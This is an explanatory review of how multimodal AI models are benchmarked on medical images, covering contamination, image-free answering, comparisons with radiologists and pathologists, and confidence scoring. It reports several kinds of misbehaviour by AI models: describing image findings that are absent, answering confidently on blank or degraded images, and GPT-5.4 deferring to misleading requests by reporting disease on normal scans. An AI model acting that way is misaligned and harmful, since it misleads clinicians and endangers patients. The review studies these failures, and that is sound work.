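The result exposes a serious flaw in the benchmark, but it doesn't show that the model is better at radiology than radiologists are. The model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, while the radiologists had no such practice. It could also get the same score if every X-ray in the test were replaced with one from another country. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore not enough to show that a model works well on X-rays from unfamiliar hospitals, even though the images come from several health systems.

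### Guessing, and the B-Clean remedy

Benchmark designers often screen out questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this method misses some of those questions. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks tested when it was told that the image was missing than when it wasn't told. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, GPT-5.1 did better without being told in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2.

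Their explanation is that a model acting as if it had an image draws on hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing openly. This is speculative, partly because the guessing prompt also asked for reasons, so two things changed at once. Whatever the cause, a tester who tells the model that the image is missing may underestimate how much it can get from the text.

Their remedy, B-Clean, runs every candidate model without images, removes each question that any of them answers correctly, and then compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro as candidates, this left 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro.

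On the remaining questions, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy with images fell from 77.8% to 52.3% on MedXpertQA-MM and from 68.8% to 23.2% on MicroVQA. On MMMU-Pro, the three models still scored 67% to 73%. The remaining questions excluded any that one of the models had answered correctly without the image, so the models were clearly using the images on MMMU-Pro.

However, B-Clean removes too many questions. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, and B-Clean would discard all of those even if the text contained no clues. Every model used in the filtering also got the remaining questions wrong from the text alone, so a model that still relies on the text will tend to score below chance. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA. The test of GPT-4V on images that CLIP got wrong had a similar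 flaw.

Asadi and colleagues warn that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. Even those comparisons are imprecise. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two of the three benchmarks, but they were only one or two points apart after cleaning, which is within the margin of error for about 500 questions.

### Removing, reordering and swapping

Removing the image shows how much a model can do without it, but not how the model does it. Gu, Fu and colleagues tried to find out with six tests in their 2025 preprint, *The Illusion of Readiness*. *Nature Medicine* published a later version in June 2026. Each case came from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) or *JAMA* and paired a short patient history with one or more images. The table gives the preprint's accuracy figures, in percent, for four of the six models.

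| Test | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA, with images | 86.6 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 69.9 |
| JAMA, text only | 82.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 68.9 |
| NEJM, with images | 80.9 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 66.9 |
| NEJM, text only | 67.6 | 65.0 | 67.0 | 37.3 |
| 175 image-dependent NEJM questions, with images | 66.3 | 67.4 | 61.7 | 46.3 |
| Same questions, text only | 37.7 | 37.1 | 37.7 | 3.4 |
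| Text only, options reordered | 32.0 | 33.1 | 31.4 | 0.6 |
| Text only, all wrong options replaced | 20.0 | 17.1 | 20.0 | 2.3 |
| With images, all wrong options replaced | 90.9 | 92.6 | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| 40 NEJM questions, original image | 83.3 | 80.8 | 76.7 | 36.7 |
| Same questions, image swapped | 51.7 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 41.7 |

Clinicians agreed that nobody could answer the 175 image-dependent questions from the text alone. Without the images, three of the models in the table still scored about 37%, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4o often refused to answer, as a doctor would want, so it scored 3.4%.

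Gu and colleagues then reordered the answer options. In the text-only setting, GPT-5 answered about ten fewer of the 175 questions correctly. A drop that small could be due to chance, and the score of a fourth OpenAI model, o4-mini, did not change.

Replacing the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions had a much larger effect. Text-only accuracy fell to about the level of guessing when all four were replaced. The researchers took this as a sign that models rely on learned associations between questions and options. The drop is also evidence against the simplest form of contamination, because a model that had memorised the right answer should still pick it from among irrelevant options. A likelier explanation is that the original options contained clues when read together. For instance, the wrong answers might all be variations on the right one.

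In another variant, the team replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". They report that this helped all the models, although their table shows o3's accuracy without images falling from 37.7% to 34.3%. A model that rules out "Unknown" and guesses among the other four options gains 5 points by chance. Most of the changes were close to that, so the models seem to have treated "Unknown" as a wrong answer rather than a way to abstain.

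For the swap test, Gu and colleagues chose 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The team interprets such falls as brittle reliance on learned links between images and answers, but the score after the swap is also good evidence that GPT-5 used the images. If it had ignored them, it would have repeated its old answers and scored at most 16.7%, because it could have been right only on questions it had previously got wrong. The team acknowledges that the new images may have been harder to read, which could explain some of the remaining errors.

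In the sixth test, the team asked the models to reason step by step on about 100 questions, which lowered the accuracy of every model except o4-mini. The team also found correct answers whose explanations described features that were not in the image. A convincing explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model has read an X-ray correctly.

All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so their results may not apply to current systems. Gemini 3 Pro's results in *Mirage* suggest that some newer models depend more on the images. The swap and replacement tests are still useful because anyone can repeat them on a new model.

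### A radiology board exam

Exam questions that are not freely available online reduce the risk of contamination. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* (Hirano, Miki and colleagues, 2025) used 233 questions from the Japanese board exam for diagnostic radiology, which only members of the national radiology society can download. Each question had five options and at least one image.

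OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, answering 168 questions (72%) correctly with the images and 156 (67%) without. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.126). Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 162 (70%) correctly with the images and 137 (59%) without, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). GPT-4.5 also did significantly better with the images, but the other five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not.

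o3 had the highest overall score, but the images seem to have helped Gemini more. Two radiologists rated the models' explanations without knowing which model had written each one. Both gave Gemini the highest scores, though its lead over o3 was significant in only one radiologist's ratings.

The text-only prompt told the models there would be no images. If the other models behave like GPT-5.1, they might have scored higher without that warning, and these figures would then overstate how much the images helped.

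### Measured evidence of contamination

Models that score high without images may have trained on the test questions. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) tests open models for this. One method compares the probability a model assigns to a dataset's questions in their published order with the probability it assigns to them in a random order. The published order should be no more probable for a model that has never seen the dataset, but it may be more probable for one that trained on the published file.

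One test compared each benchmark's published order with 10,000 random ones. For the open model Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE, only about 5 in 10,000 random orders were at least as probable as the published one. On a public copy of OmniMedVQA, the published order was unusually probable under all five models tested, including MedGemma, but not under BLIP-2, an older general model that is unlikely to have seen medical benchmarks. VQA-RAD showed no such signs of exposure.

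On a pathology benchmark, one model showed signs of having seen the questions in their published order, but so did BLIP-2, the control. This is probably because the benchmark groups questions by source slide, which makes the published order easier to predict even for a model that has never seen it. Two other popular detection methods also flagged BLIP-2, and the team advises against using either one alone.

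The team also compared the benchmark images with 1.85 million figures from medical papers, a common source of training data. They found a very close match for 4.2% or 19.8% of the SLAKE images, depending on which network measured similarity. The researchers checked 20 of the flagged images by eye and found that the matches were scans of the same type and view but of different patients, with at most one unclear case. This is a medical example of the domain contamination that Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied with drawings.

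None of this shows how many points contamination adds to a score. The order test also needs the probability a model assigns to an existing text, which is usually unavailable for closed models.

For closed models, a tester can write new questions instead. The AI-data company Mercor built a held-out version of MedXpertQA-MM with 200 questions and ran five models from 2026 on it. All five scored lower than on the public version. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 79.5% to 64.7%, Claude Opus 5 from 79.8% to 64.1% and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 83.5% to 62.7%. Contamination would produce drops like these, but so would harder questions. Giving both sets to the same doctors would help distinguish between these explanations.

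### Why training permits a model to ignore the image

Contamination cannot explain why models describe images that don't exist. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, blame the training objective. During ordinary training, a model receives an image V and a question Q, and its loss is −log p(A), where p(A) is the probability it gave to the correct answer A. Their first proposition compares the best possible model with the best model that ignores images:

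loss ignoring images − best possible loss = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. A model loses less by ignoring the images when the answers are more predictable. For yes-or-no questions that the image always settles, it loses 1 bit per question if half the answers are "no", but only 0.47 bits if nine in ten are "no".

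The proposition follows almost directly from the definitions. It shows that a low training loss is not enough to prove that a model uses images. It doesn't show that training produces models that ignore images, since the best model uses them as long as they contain any extra information. Ahmed and colleagues add that the language part of a model has usually had extensive training before it is given any images, so it may pick up clues in the text first.

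Their second proposition is that ordinary training data never contain missing or mismatched images, so the loss doesn't control how a model responds in those cases. The team supposes that the model answers as if it had been given the most likely image for the question. Images tend to enter datasets because they show something noteworthy, so the most likely medical image would often show disease. This explanation fits the bias that Asadi and colleagues found, but it remains a conjecture.

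An experiment supports the second proposition more directly. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions paired only with the correct images. Its mirage rate, the share of blank or wrong images that it treated as if they supported the question, rose from 45% to 96%. When the training also included blank images, with an instruction to decline them, the model stopped answering when the image was blank but still answered for 92% of wrong images.

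The team's remedy, TIDE, therefore covers both. It first trains the link between the image network and the language model to distinguish the correct image for a question from incorrect ones. It then shows the model each question with the correct image, a blank, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field, and trains it to decline to answer in the last three cases. In 15 training runs on ten open models, the mirage rate fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The first stage alone did not reduce mirages, so most of the benefit seems to come from the second.

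TIDE is least effective on wrong images from the same field, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate fell only from 38% to 24%. In a hospital, such an image could be another patient's X-ray filed under the wrong name. The model also refused more of the correct images, 15% on average, up from 3%. In one run on another model, InternVL3-8B, refusals of correct images reached 44%.

An unfamiliar hospital is more likely to send a poor image than a blank one. Refusals by a version of Qwen trained with only the second stage rose from 22% to 75% as the team blurred valid images. That increase is good only if a doctor couldn't read the blurred images either.

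Models without such training may keep answering. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) took images that MedGemma had classified correctly and confidently, and added blur or noise in steps until the images were black. They looked for the step at which the share of confident, correct answers fell to the level a program could reach by always giving the same answer. At that step, MedGemma still answered in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of damage, even though it could abstain. Some of those images may still have been readable, so some of the answers may have been justified.

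### Separating context from test artefacts

A radiologist who knows that a patient has a fever and a cough is right to consider pneumonia more likely, and it is reasonable for a model to do the same. Each JAMA case comes with a short patient history, and the clinicians who rated benchmarks for Gu and colleagues judged that most of the cases could be solved from the text, so the small drop in accuracy without images is not alarming.

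A clue in the text is an artefact if it would not exist in a clinic. A patient's age and symptoms would exist there, but a set of five answer options would not. Replacing the wrong options tests whether a model relies on such artefacts, because accuracy that comes from the patient's history should remain after the change. On the 175 image-dependent NEJM questions, it did not. Another check is to have doctors answer the questions without images. If they do as well as the model, the text probably contains real clinical information. If they do no better than chance while the model does much better, an artefact is more likely, though the model may also have learned better than the doctors which diagnoses are common in such quizzes.

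Clinicians' opinions about which questions need an image are less reliable than their actual scores would be. Clinicians who worked with Gu and colleagues rated VQA-RAD as dependent on images, but Hao and Floresca found that the wording of its questions often hints at the answer. Without showing MedGemma any images, they measured how much higher a probability it assigned to the correct answer when given the real question instead of a neutral one. This measure predicted which questions the model would answer correctly and confidently with the image (AUC 0.677).

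Comparing a model's answers with and without the image is not enough to establish whether the model used the image for a particular answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this comparison to label answers as mirage-like but notes that the label is only a proxy. A doctor might suspect pneumonia from the history, see it on the X-ray and give the same answer both times. Swapping in an X-ray that shows something else is a better test, because a reader who used the image should change the answer or at least point out the conflict.

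Even legitimate context makes distribution shift harder to measure. One hospital's request forms may describe symptoms in detail while another's give only a few words, so a model's accuracy could differ between the hospitals even if it read both sets of X-rays equally well. Researchers would need to measure accuracy with and without images at each hospital and compare how much the images add. They would also need questions on which images improve accuracy. In the ten fields that Ahmed and colleagues tested, images raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points. Where the gain is only 1 point, accuracy would hardly change even if a new scanner made every image unreadable.

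## Comparisons with radiologists and pathologists on new cases

Researchers can largely avoid contamination by taking unpublished cases from hospital archives. If doctors read the same cases, their scores also show whether a competent reader could pass the test.

Comparing models with radiologists and pathologists on new cases has several weaknesses. If testers choose rare or difficult cases, the results are a poor guide to performance in routine practice. Testers often supply one image per patient, while a real CT scan has hundreds of slices and the radiologist usually knows why the patient came in. New patients may also come from a familiar hospital, so a study must still compare results across sources to measure the effect of distribution shift.

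### The RSNA's held-out chest X-rays

Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) built a test for the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) from 13,735 unreleased X-rays and their reports, described in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*. GPT-4o extracted the abnormal findings from the reports, and a smaller model sorted them into 12 labels. Seventeen chest radiologists from ten institutions in four countries then checked the labels on 1,000 of the X-rays, three radiologists per image. The team chose 200 of the 381 images for which at least two radiologists accepted every label, favouring images with rarer or multiple findings.

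The team published 100 of these images, chosen at random, and reserved the other 100 for the RSNA's own tests of models. The two halves should therefore be about equally hard, whereas Mercor's held-out exam questions may have been harder than the public ones. A model that does much better on the public half was probably trained on it. But with only 100 images in each half, the difference between the two scores has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/100), or 11 percentage points, for a model that is right on about 80% of images, so the test would miss modest contamination.

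Keeping only images on which radiologists agreed makes the answers more reliable but also removes many of the ambiguous images that make the job hard. Even so, agreement was weak for airspace opacity, a whitish area in the lung that pneumonia can cause. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, it was 0.48, compared with 0.74 to 0.81 for most other findings. A model marked wrong on airspace opacity may simply have given the same answer as a minority of radiologists.

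The dataset's method is good, but there are no results yet. Wei and colleagues report no model scores, and their paper is the only work listed in RSNA Benchmarks' *Publications* (2026).

### Radiology's Last Exam

The best-known comparison with doctors is *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. Radiologists and trainees at several institutions contributed cases, and two experienced radiologists picked 50 difficult ones: 24 CT images, 13 MRI images and 13 X-rays. Each case had a single clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from one image, and a reverse image search found no copies online.

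Four radiologists, four trainees and five AI models each named the most specific diagnosis they could. An exact answer earned 1 point and a partly correct one 0.5. The team ran each model three times and averaged the scores.

| Reader | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% | 75–90% |
| Trainees | 45% | 39–52% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 20–42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 19–39% |
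| o3 | 23% | 14–33% |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 0–3% |

Some of the same models do far better in exams. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (Von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) cites a radiology board exam with many images on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76% and o3 75%, slightly above the average human candidate's 72.9%. The format probably explains much of the difference. RadLE gave models neither answer options nor patient history. Either can help a model that reads images badly, as o3's high score without images on the Japanese board exam suggests.

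RadLE's deliberately hard cases are another part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. Von der Stück and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 or earlier on 180 images from a German university hospital. The cases varied widely in severity, and two radiologists chose the image that showed each disease most clearly. The models named the right diagnosis 10.6% of the time from the image alone, and 24.0% when also given the patient's age, sex and main complaint. In 74% of answers, they described at least one finding that was not in the image. No doctors took this test, so it is unclear how well radiologists would have done with a single image.

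RadLE's human scores also contain an inconsistency. Datta and colleagues give the trainees' overall score as 45%, but list the trainees' scores by scan type as 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. An average cannot be lower than all of its parts, and weighting these scores by the number of cases gives 56%. The same calculation gives radiologists 87% instead of 83%, while the models' overall scores are consistent with their scores by scan type. Radiologists have a large lead with either figure, but the trainees' score matters for the lab's next announcement.

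In November 2025, the lab gave the same 50 cases to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 51% in a single run through Google's web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the API (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*). Both scores are well above GPT-5's 30% three months earlier. In one case of appendicitis, GPT-5 had diagnosed a bowel obstruction caused by one section of intestine sliding into another, while Gemini 3 Pro identified the inflamed appendix.

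The claim in the title is less well supported. With 50 cases, a score of 51% has a margin of error of up to 14 points, and the trainees' true average may have been 56%. "About level with trainees" would be a safer description.

Reusing private cases can also make them less private, because testers have to send the images to the companies. For the first test, the lab turned off data sharing and used temporary chats where it could. The prompt contained no answers, so even a company that kept the images would have had to work out the diagnoses itself. Leakage therefore probably doesn't explain Gemini's improvement.

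### Confidence scoring in RadLE 2.0

The first RadLE prompt required a diagnosis with no statement of uncertainty, so a model that followed it could not abstain. RadLE 2.0, which appeared in July 2026, lets readers answer "I don't know" or give a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4. It has 200 cases, and the lab compared 16 models with a panel of radiologists.

Datta told ReachMD, a medical broadcaster, that a correct answer earns points equal to the stated confidence and a wrong one loses the same number. The maximum total is 2,000 points, or 10 per case, so the lab must rescale the confidence levels, perhaps by multiplying them by 2.5.

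Suppose a reader has a probability p of being right and stakes s points. The expected score is

ps − (1 − p)s = s(2p − 1)

"I don't know" scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only when p is above one half. At the full stake of 10 points, a reader with an 80% chance of being right expects to gain 6 points, and one with a 30% chance expects to lose 4. A model that was always fully confident but right on only 30% of the 200 cases would finish with −800 points, far below the zero it would get by answering "I don't know" every time.

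This rule rewards readers for knowing whether they are more likely right than wrong, but not for stating their confidence more accurately than that. When p is above one half, the expected score rises linearly with s, so staking the maximum gives the best expected score. For example, a reader who is 60% sure and honestly reports middling confidence by staking 5 points expects to gain 1 point, but would expect to gain 2 by claiming certainty. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. This rule is not proper, so a high RadLE 2.0 score does not imply a low expected calibration error.

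Setting the reward and penalty equal is also a choice. If a wrong diagnosis does c times as much harm as a right one does good, answering is worthwhile only when p is above c/(1 + c). For c = 9, the threshold is 90%. A clinic worried about missed cancers would probably want a threshold closer to 90% than to 50%.

The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the human experts scored 988.7 points and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. A reader who answered every case with full confidence would need to get about 75% of cases right to match the experts and 69% to match Claude.

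Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, with accuracy close to that of the experts. But Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored highest on the lab's handover index, which combines how reliable a model is on the cases it handles alone, how many it handles alone and how well it passes uncertain ones to a specialist.

The model with the most correct diagnoses doesn't always score the most points. Suppose one model answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 120 right, while another answers only 130, also with full confidence, and gets 100 right. The first scores 10 × (120 − 80) = 400, and the second scores 10 × (100 − 30) = 700.

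Open-weight models and models trained for medicine did badly on this measure. According to The Decoder, they answered nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The lab's researchers think several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often.

Gemini 3 Pro was at least 26 points behind the radiologists on the first RadLE and nearly level with them in accuracy on the second. The cases had changed, but the new "I don't know" option may also explain part of the smaller gap. The accuracy index covers all 200 cases, so a radiologist's "I don't know" presumably lowers accuracy as much as a wrong diagnosis. If so, the near-tie partly reflects the doctors' caution, and the 231-point gap on the main measure is the better comparison.

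The lab plans to keep adding models, but by early December 2026 it had apparently published no results for the GPT-6 series, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. Given Gemini 3 Pro's jump in late 2025, 758 may no longer be the best score a model can reach.

RadLE's published results also do not compare hospitals. Datta told ReachMD that models that work well in the United States work less well in India, and vice versa. He also said that models trained in northern India often miss obvious fluid around the lungs on X-rays from southern India. That would be a striking case of distribution shift, but he gave no figures.

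### Teaching cases and routine cases

*A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares cases from two sources. Its benchmark, RadM-Bench, has 360 English cases from Eurorad, a public collection of teaching cases, and 360 Chinese cases from the routine work of one large hospital. Each set has 40 cases in each of the same nine fields of radiology.

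Ten models read each patient's history, with or without images, and listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood. Two radiologists, who did not know which model had written which list, graded each diagnosis from 0 for wrong to 3 for a complete answer with location and cause. A case's score was

score = max(wᵢ × qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the grade of the diagnosis in place i, and the weights wᵢ for the five places are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A complete diagnosis in third place earns 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, slightly less than a partial diagnosis with grade 2 in first place.

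All ten models averaged below 1.5 on both sets, and all did better with images. With images, the commercial models scored lower on the hospital cases than on the teaching cases, while the Chinese open models scored higher. OpenAI's o3 fell from 1.14 to 0.79, and InternVL3-78B, an open model from Shanghai AI Lab, rose from 0.48 to 0.75.

In this natural shift, the country, the language, the mix of diseases and whether the cases had been online all changed together. To test the effect of language, the team had an AI model translate the Chinese histories into English. Scores fell for all ten models, and the drop was statistically significant for nine. The Chinese text therefore probably did not hurt the commercial models' performance, although a translation that lost medical details could have hidden some benefit from English.

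Prior exposure to Eurorad remains a plausible reason for the commercial models' decline. Nine of the ten models did better on rare diseases than on common ones in the teaching set. In the hospital set, seven did better on common diseases when given only the patient's history. Teaching collections favour rare diseases and explain them at length, so models may have learned those diseases, or the cases themselves, from the internet. Exposure alone does not explain why the Chinese models improved, but they may have been more familiar with the diseases or writing habits of a Chinese hospital.

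For the hospital cases, Wu and colleagues also tested the models on whole scans, shown as a video or a series of frames, and compared the results with those for informative slices selected by a radiologist. At the full rate of 10 frames per second, all eight models that could process the data scored 5% to 31% lower than with the selected slices. At 2 frames per second, eight of ten scored lower, and the other two, both small models, gained about 2%.

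Tests on single images therefore probably overstate how well models would do on complete scans, because a doctor has already found the slice that matters. Video compression may also have removed some detail, so the drop may not be entirely due to models failing to search the scan. RadM-Bench had no human readers, and its models date from 2025 or earlier, so it is better evidence of how changing the source and format affects models than of how current models compare with radiologists.

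### Pathologists from ten countries

The closest counterpart to RadLE for tissue slides is *DALPHIN* (Lems, Moonemans and colleagues, 2026). It uses 300 cases from institutions in six countries, covering 130 different diagnoses. Each case includes an overview of the slide and close-ups chosen by the contributing pathologist, who also supplied the reference answers.

The team published the images and questions but kept the answers on a server that scores submissions. This suits closed models, which testers usually can't download and run on a private machine. A company could train on the images, but it would have to find the answers itself.

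GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and PathChat+, a model built for pathology, answered questions on all 300 cases. For comparison, 31 pathologists reviewed a subset of 115 cases, with one specialist in the relevant field and three trainees assigned to each case. The specialists scored 20% higher than Gemini and more than twice as high as GPT-5 at recognising which organ the tissue came from.

The models also made different kinds of mistakes when they had to say whether a growth was benign or malignant.

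| Model | Benign growths called malignant | Malignant growths called benign |
|---|---|---|
| PathChat+ | 16.1% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.6% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5 | 10.7% | 33.5% |

GPT-5 missed a third of the malignant growths. Its predecessor, GPT-4V, tended to label benign lymph node patches as malignant. When pathologists were wrong about a growth, they more often chose an intermediate category, such as "uncertain", which would prompt a second look. PathChat+ never used those categories.

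Lems and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between PathChat+ and specialists on four of six tasks. The same was true of Gemini on two tasks and GPT-5 on one. This does not show that the models performed as well as the specialists. In distinguishing benign from malignant growths, which was tested on 78 cases, neither PathChat+ nor Gemini differed significantly from the specialists or the trainees. The sample was too small to tell which group the models resembled.

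### Missed disease and false alarms on chest X-rays

GPT was also more cautious than Gemini on chest X-rays. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* (Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three conditions: an enlarged heart, pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) and pleural effusion (fluid around them). It used 1,500 X-rays for each condition, split equally by sex and by whether the condition was present. The images came from the public CheXpert collection, so the models may have been trained on them. No doctors read the images for the study.

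GPT-5.4 detected only 4% of the pulmonary edema cases (about 32 of 750) and raised almost no false alarms. Gemini detected 97% but correctly cleared only 24% of the patients without edema. Claude detected 88% and cleared 46%.

GPT-5.4 missed nearly every case, but it ranked patients by risk better than Gemini did, with an AUC of 0.836 against 0.745. Haupt and colleagues calculated AUC from each model's stated confidence, counting an answer of "absent" with 70% confidence, for instance, as a 30% chance of disease. GPT-5.4 evidently assigned higher chances to sick patients but still usually answered "absent". A hospital could lower the threshold for an alarm, but it would need its own labelled X-rays to choose a threshold that worked there.

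For a rough human comparison, Haupt and colleagues cite an older study in which radiologists had AUCs of 0.888 for an enlarged heart, 0.910 for edema and 0.900 for effusion. GPT-5.4's AUCs were 0.859, 0.836 and 0.883, in the same order. The older study used different images and labels, so these figures cannot show how far apart the model and the radiologists are.

Differences between men and women were mostly small. All three models had AUCs 0.007 to 0.045 higher in men for an enlarged heart and for edema. The clearest gaps were in false alarms. Gemini correctly cleared 49% of men and 41% of women without an enlarged heart, and Claude correctly cleared 50% of men and 42% of women without edema. The team made 27 comparisons by sex (three models, three conditions and three measures), so one or two apparently clear differences would be expected by chance. It would still be useful for hospitals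 to check false alarms separately for women, because the models' overall scores don't show either gap.

### A specialised model for brain scans

PathChat+ did better than the general models on tissue images, while the medical models in RadLE 2.0 did worse than the best general ones. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, November 2026) helps explain these conflicting results. Zhao, Rao and colleagues trained Neuro-VL on nearly a million brain and other neurological scans from the University of Michigan's hospitals. They built it from an open general language model, Qwen3-8B, and an image network designed for complete scans.

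The researchers tested Neuro-VL on Michigan scans from after July 2025, which they had kept out of training, and on 24 public datasets from 21 countries. The 31,975 questions covered where an abnormality was, what it looked like and what disease it indicated. Across 17 combinations of task and data source, Neuro-VL beat GPT-5.4 by an average of 15.9 percentage points and Google's Gemma 4 by 16.9. It beat each model on 16 of the 17, so its lead extended well beyond the hospitals that supplied its training data.

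Neuro-VL did have an advantage in question format. The team used GPT-5 models to turn radiologists' reports into training questions, and many of the test questions also came from reports. The general models had no comparable training.

Specialisation alone did not guarantee better results than general-purpose models. Neuro-VL beat NeuroVFM, an earlier model for brain scans, by 23.0 points, which implies that GPT-5.4 beat NeuroVFM by about 7. MedGemma 1.5, a medical model, also trailed Neuro-VL by more than the general-purpose Gemma 4 did.

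Zhao and colleagues then tested how the models responded to misleading requests. They used 320 normal scans and 246 scans that showed either a glioma (a type of brain tumour) or a stroke. A model succeeded if it did not report serious disease on a normal scan, or if its interpretation of an abnormal scan fitted the true diagnosis.

| Scan and request | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scan, neutral request | 96.1% | 87.7% |
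| Normal scan, request assumes a disease | 95.6% | 64.1% |
| Normal scan, request assumes a disease and its location | 97.3% | 51.4% |
| Tumour or stroke, request gives the right diagnosis | 95.1% | 99.6% |
| Tumour or stroke, request gives the wrong diagnosis | 90.2% | 44.5% |

GPT-5.4's 99.6% when the suggested diagnosis was correct is less impressive given its 44.5% when the suggestion was wrong, because a model that simply repeated the suggestion would score 100% and zero. GPT-5.4 was evidently using the scans to some extent, but it often followed the request instead. Neuro-VL's training included examples of correcting false assumptions, which probably accounts for much of its advantage here.

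These results also show that GPT-5.4 is not always cautious. It missed nearly all the edema on chest X-rays when asked a neutral question, but it reported serious disease on almost half of the normal brain scans when the request assumed a disease in a particular place. A hospital that measured the model's false alarms with neutral questions could badly underestimate how many there would be when doctors who already suspect something use it.

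The most likely reason medical models do well in one study and badly in another is how closely their training matches the test. Neuro-VL learned from a huge private collection of the same kind of scan it was tested on. RadLE covers many parts of the body and includes unusual diseases, so training on a narrow collection would help less there. Differences in the general models' size and in the question format may also matter. To separate these explanations, researchers could give Neuro-VL, a current general model and several neuroradiologists the same unpublished brain scans and let all of them abstain.

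## Adapting a general model with examples in the prompt

Neuro-VL needed nearly a million scans, far more than most hospitals could supply. In-context learning needs far fewer images and works with closed models. Staff choose a few images with confirmed diagnoses and send them to the model along with each new case. They need no training hardware, and they can swap the examples the same day if a scanner changes or a new disease appears.

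A typical prompt contains the labelled images, the new image, the list of allowed diagnoses and instructions for formatting the answer. The examples affect only that request, so the hospital has to send them again with the next patient's image.

Han and colleagues tested GPT-4V with examples in the prompt in 2023. For Camelyon17, they told the model, "The first image is normal and the second image is tumor", and asked what the third image was. Both examples came from one hospital and the third image from another. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on Camelyon17, 8.4 on COVID and 16.67 on NIH-Chest. The team had reduced each dataset to two classes, so the NIH-Chest gain does not apply to the full task of choosing among 15 labels. That gain is also one-sixth to two decimal places, which suggests few test images.

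In one published case, GPT-4V called a normal chest X-ray pneumonia, with a stated confidence of 0.85. Adding one example of each class to the prompt corrected the answer to normal, but the stated confidence was still 0.85, so it couldn't be used to tell the right answer from the wrong one.

### Choosing the example

Zhou and colleagues tested how much the choice of example affects accuracy. They gave Gemini Pro one labelled image from a different source than the test image, using samples of 450 images. The table shows percent accuracy for three ways of choosing the example.

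| Dataset | No example | Random example | Most similar image | Most similar image, trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 54.2 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 62.8 |
| HAM10000 | 32.6 | 25.7 | 28.7 | 40.9 |
| NIH-Chest | 13.3 | 9.0 | 10.4 | 13.4 |
| COVID | 52.8 | 44.5 | 51.7 | 54.2 |

A random example lowered accuracy on all four datasets, though only very slightly on Camelyon17. The paper's text reports smaller losses for HAM10000 and NIH-Chest than its table does. The drop in accuracy seems to contradict the GPT-4V experiment, where examples helped. A likely reason is that GPT-4V was given one example of every possible answer, while Gemini was given only one example. If the 15 NIH-Chest labels were equally common, a single random example would have the wrong label 93% of the time, and a model that tended to repeat that label would do worse than with no example.

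The team then tested Gemini on 77 patches from one Camelyon17 hospital, trying 50 different examples with each patch, one at a time. Without an example, Gemini was right on 44 of the 77, according to the paper, although the percentage it gives, 54.55%, corresponds to 42. For 73 patches, at least one of the 50 examples led to the right answer, which the paper describes as a potential gain of 40 percentage points.

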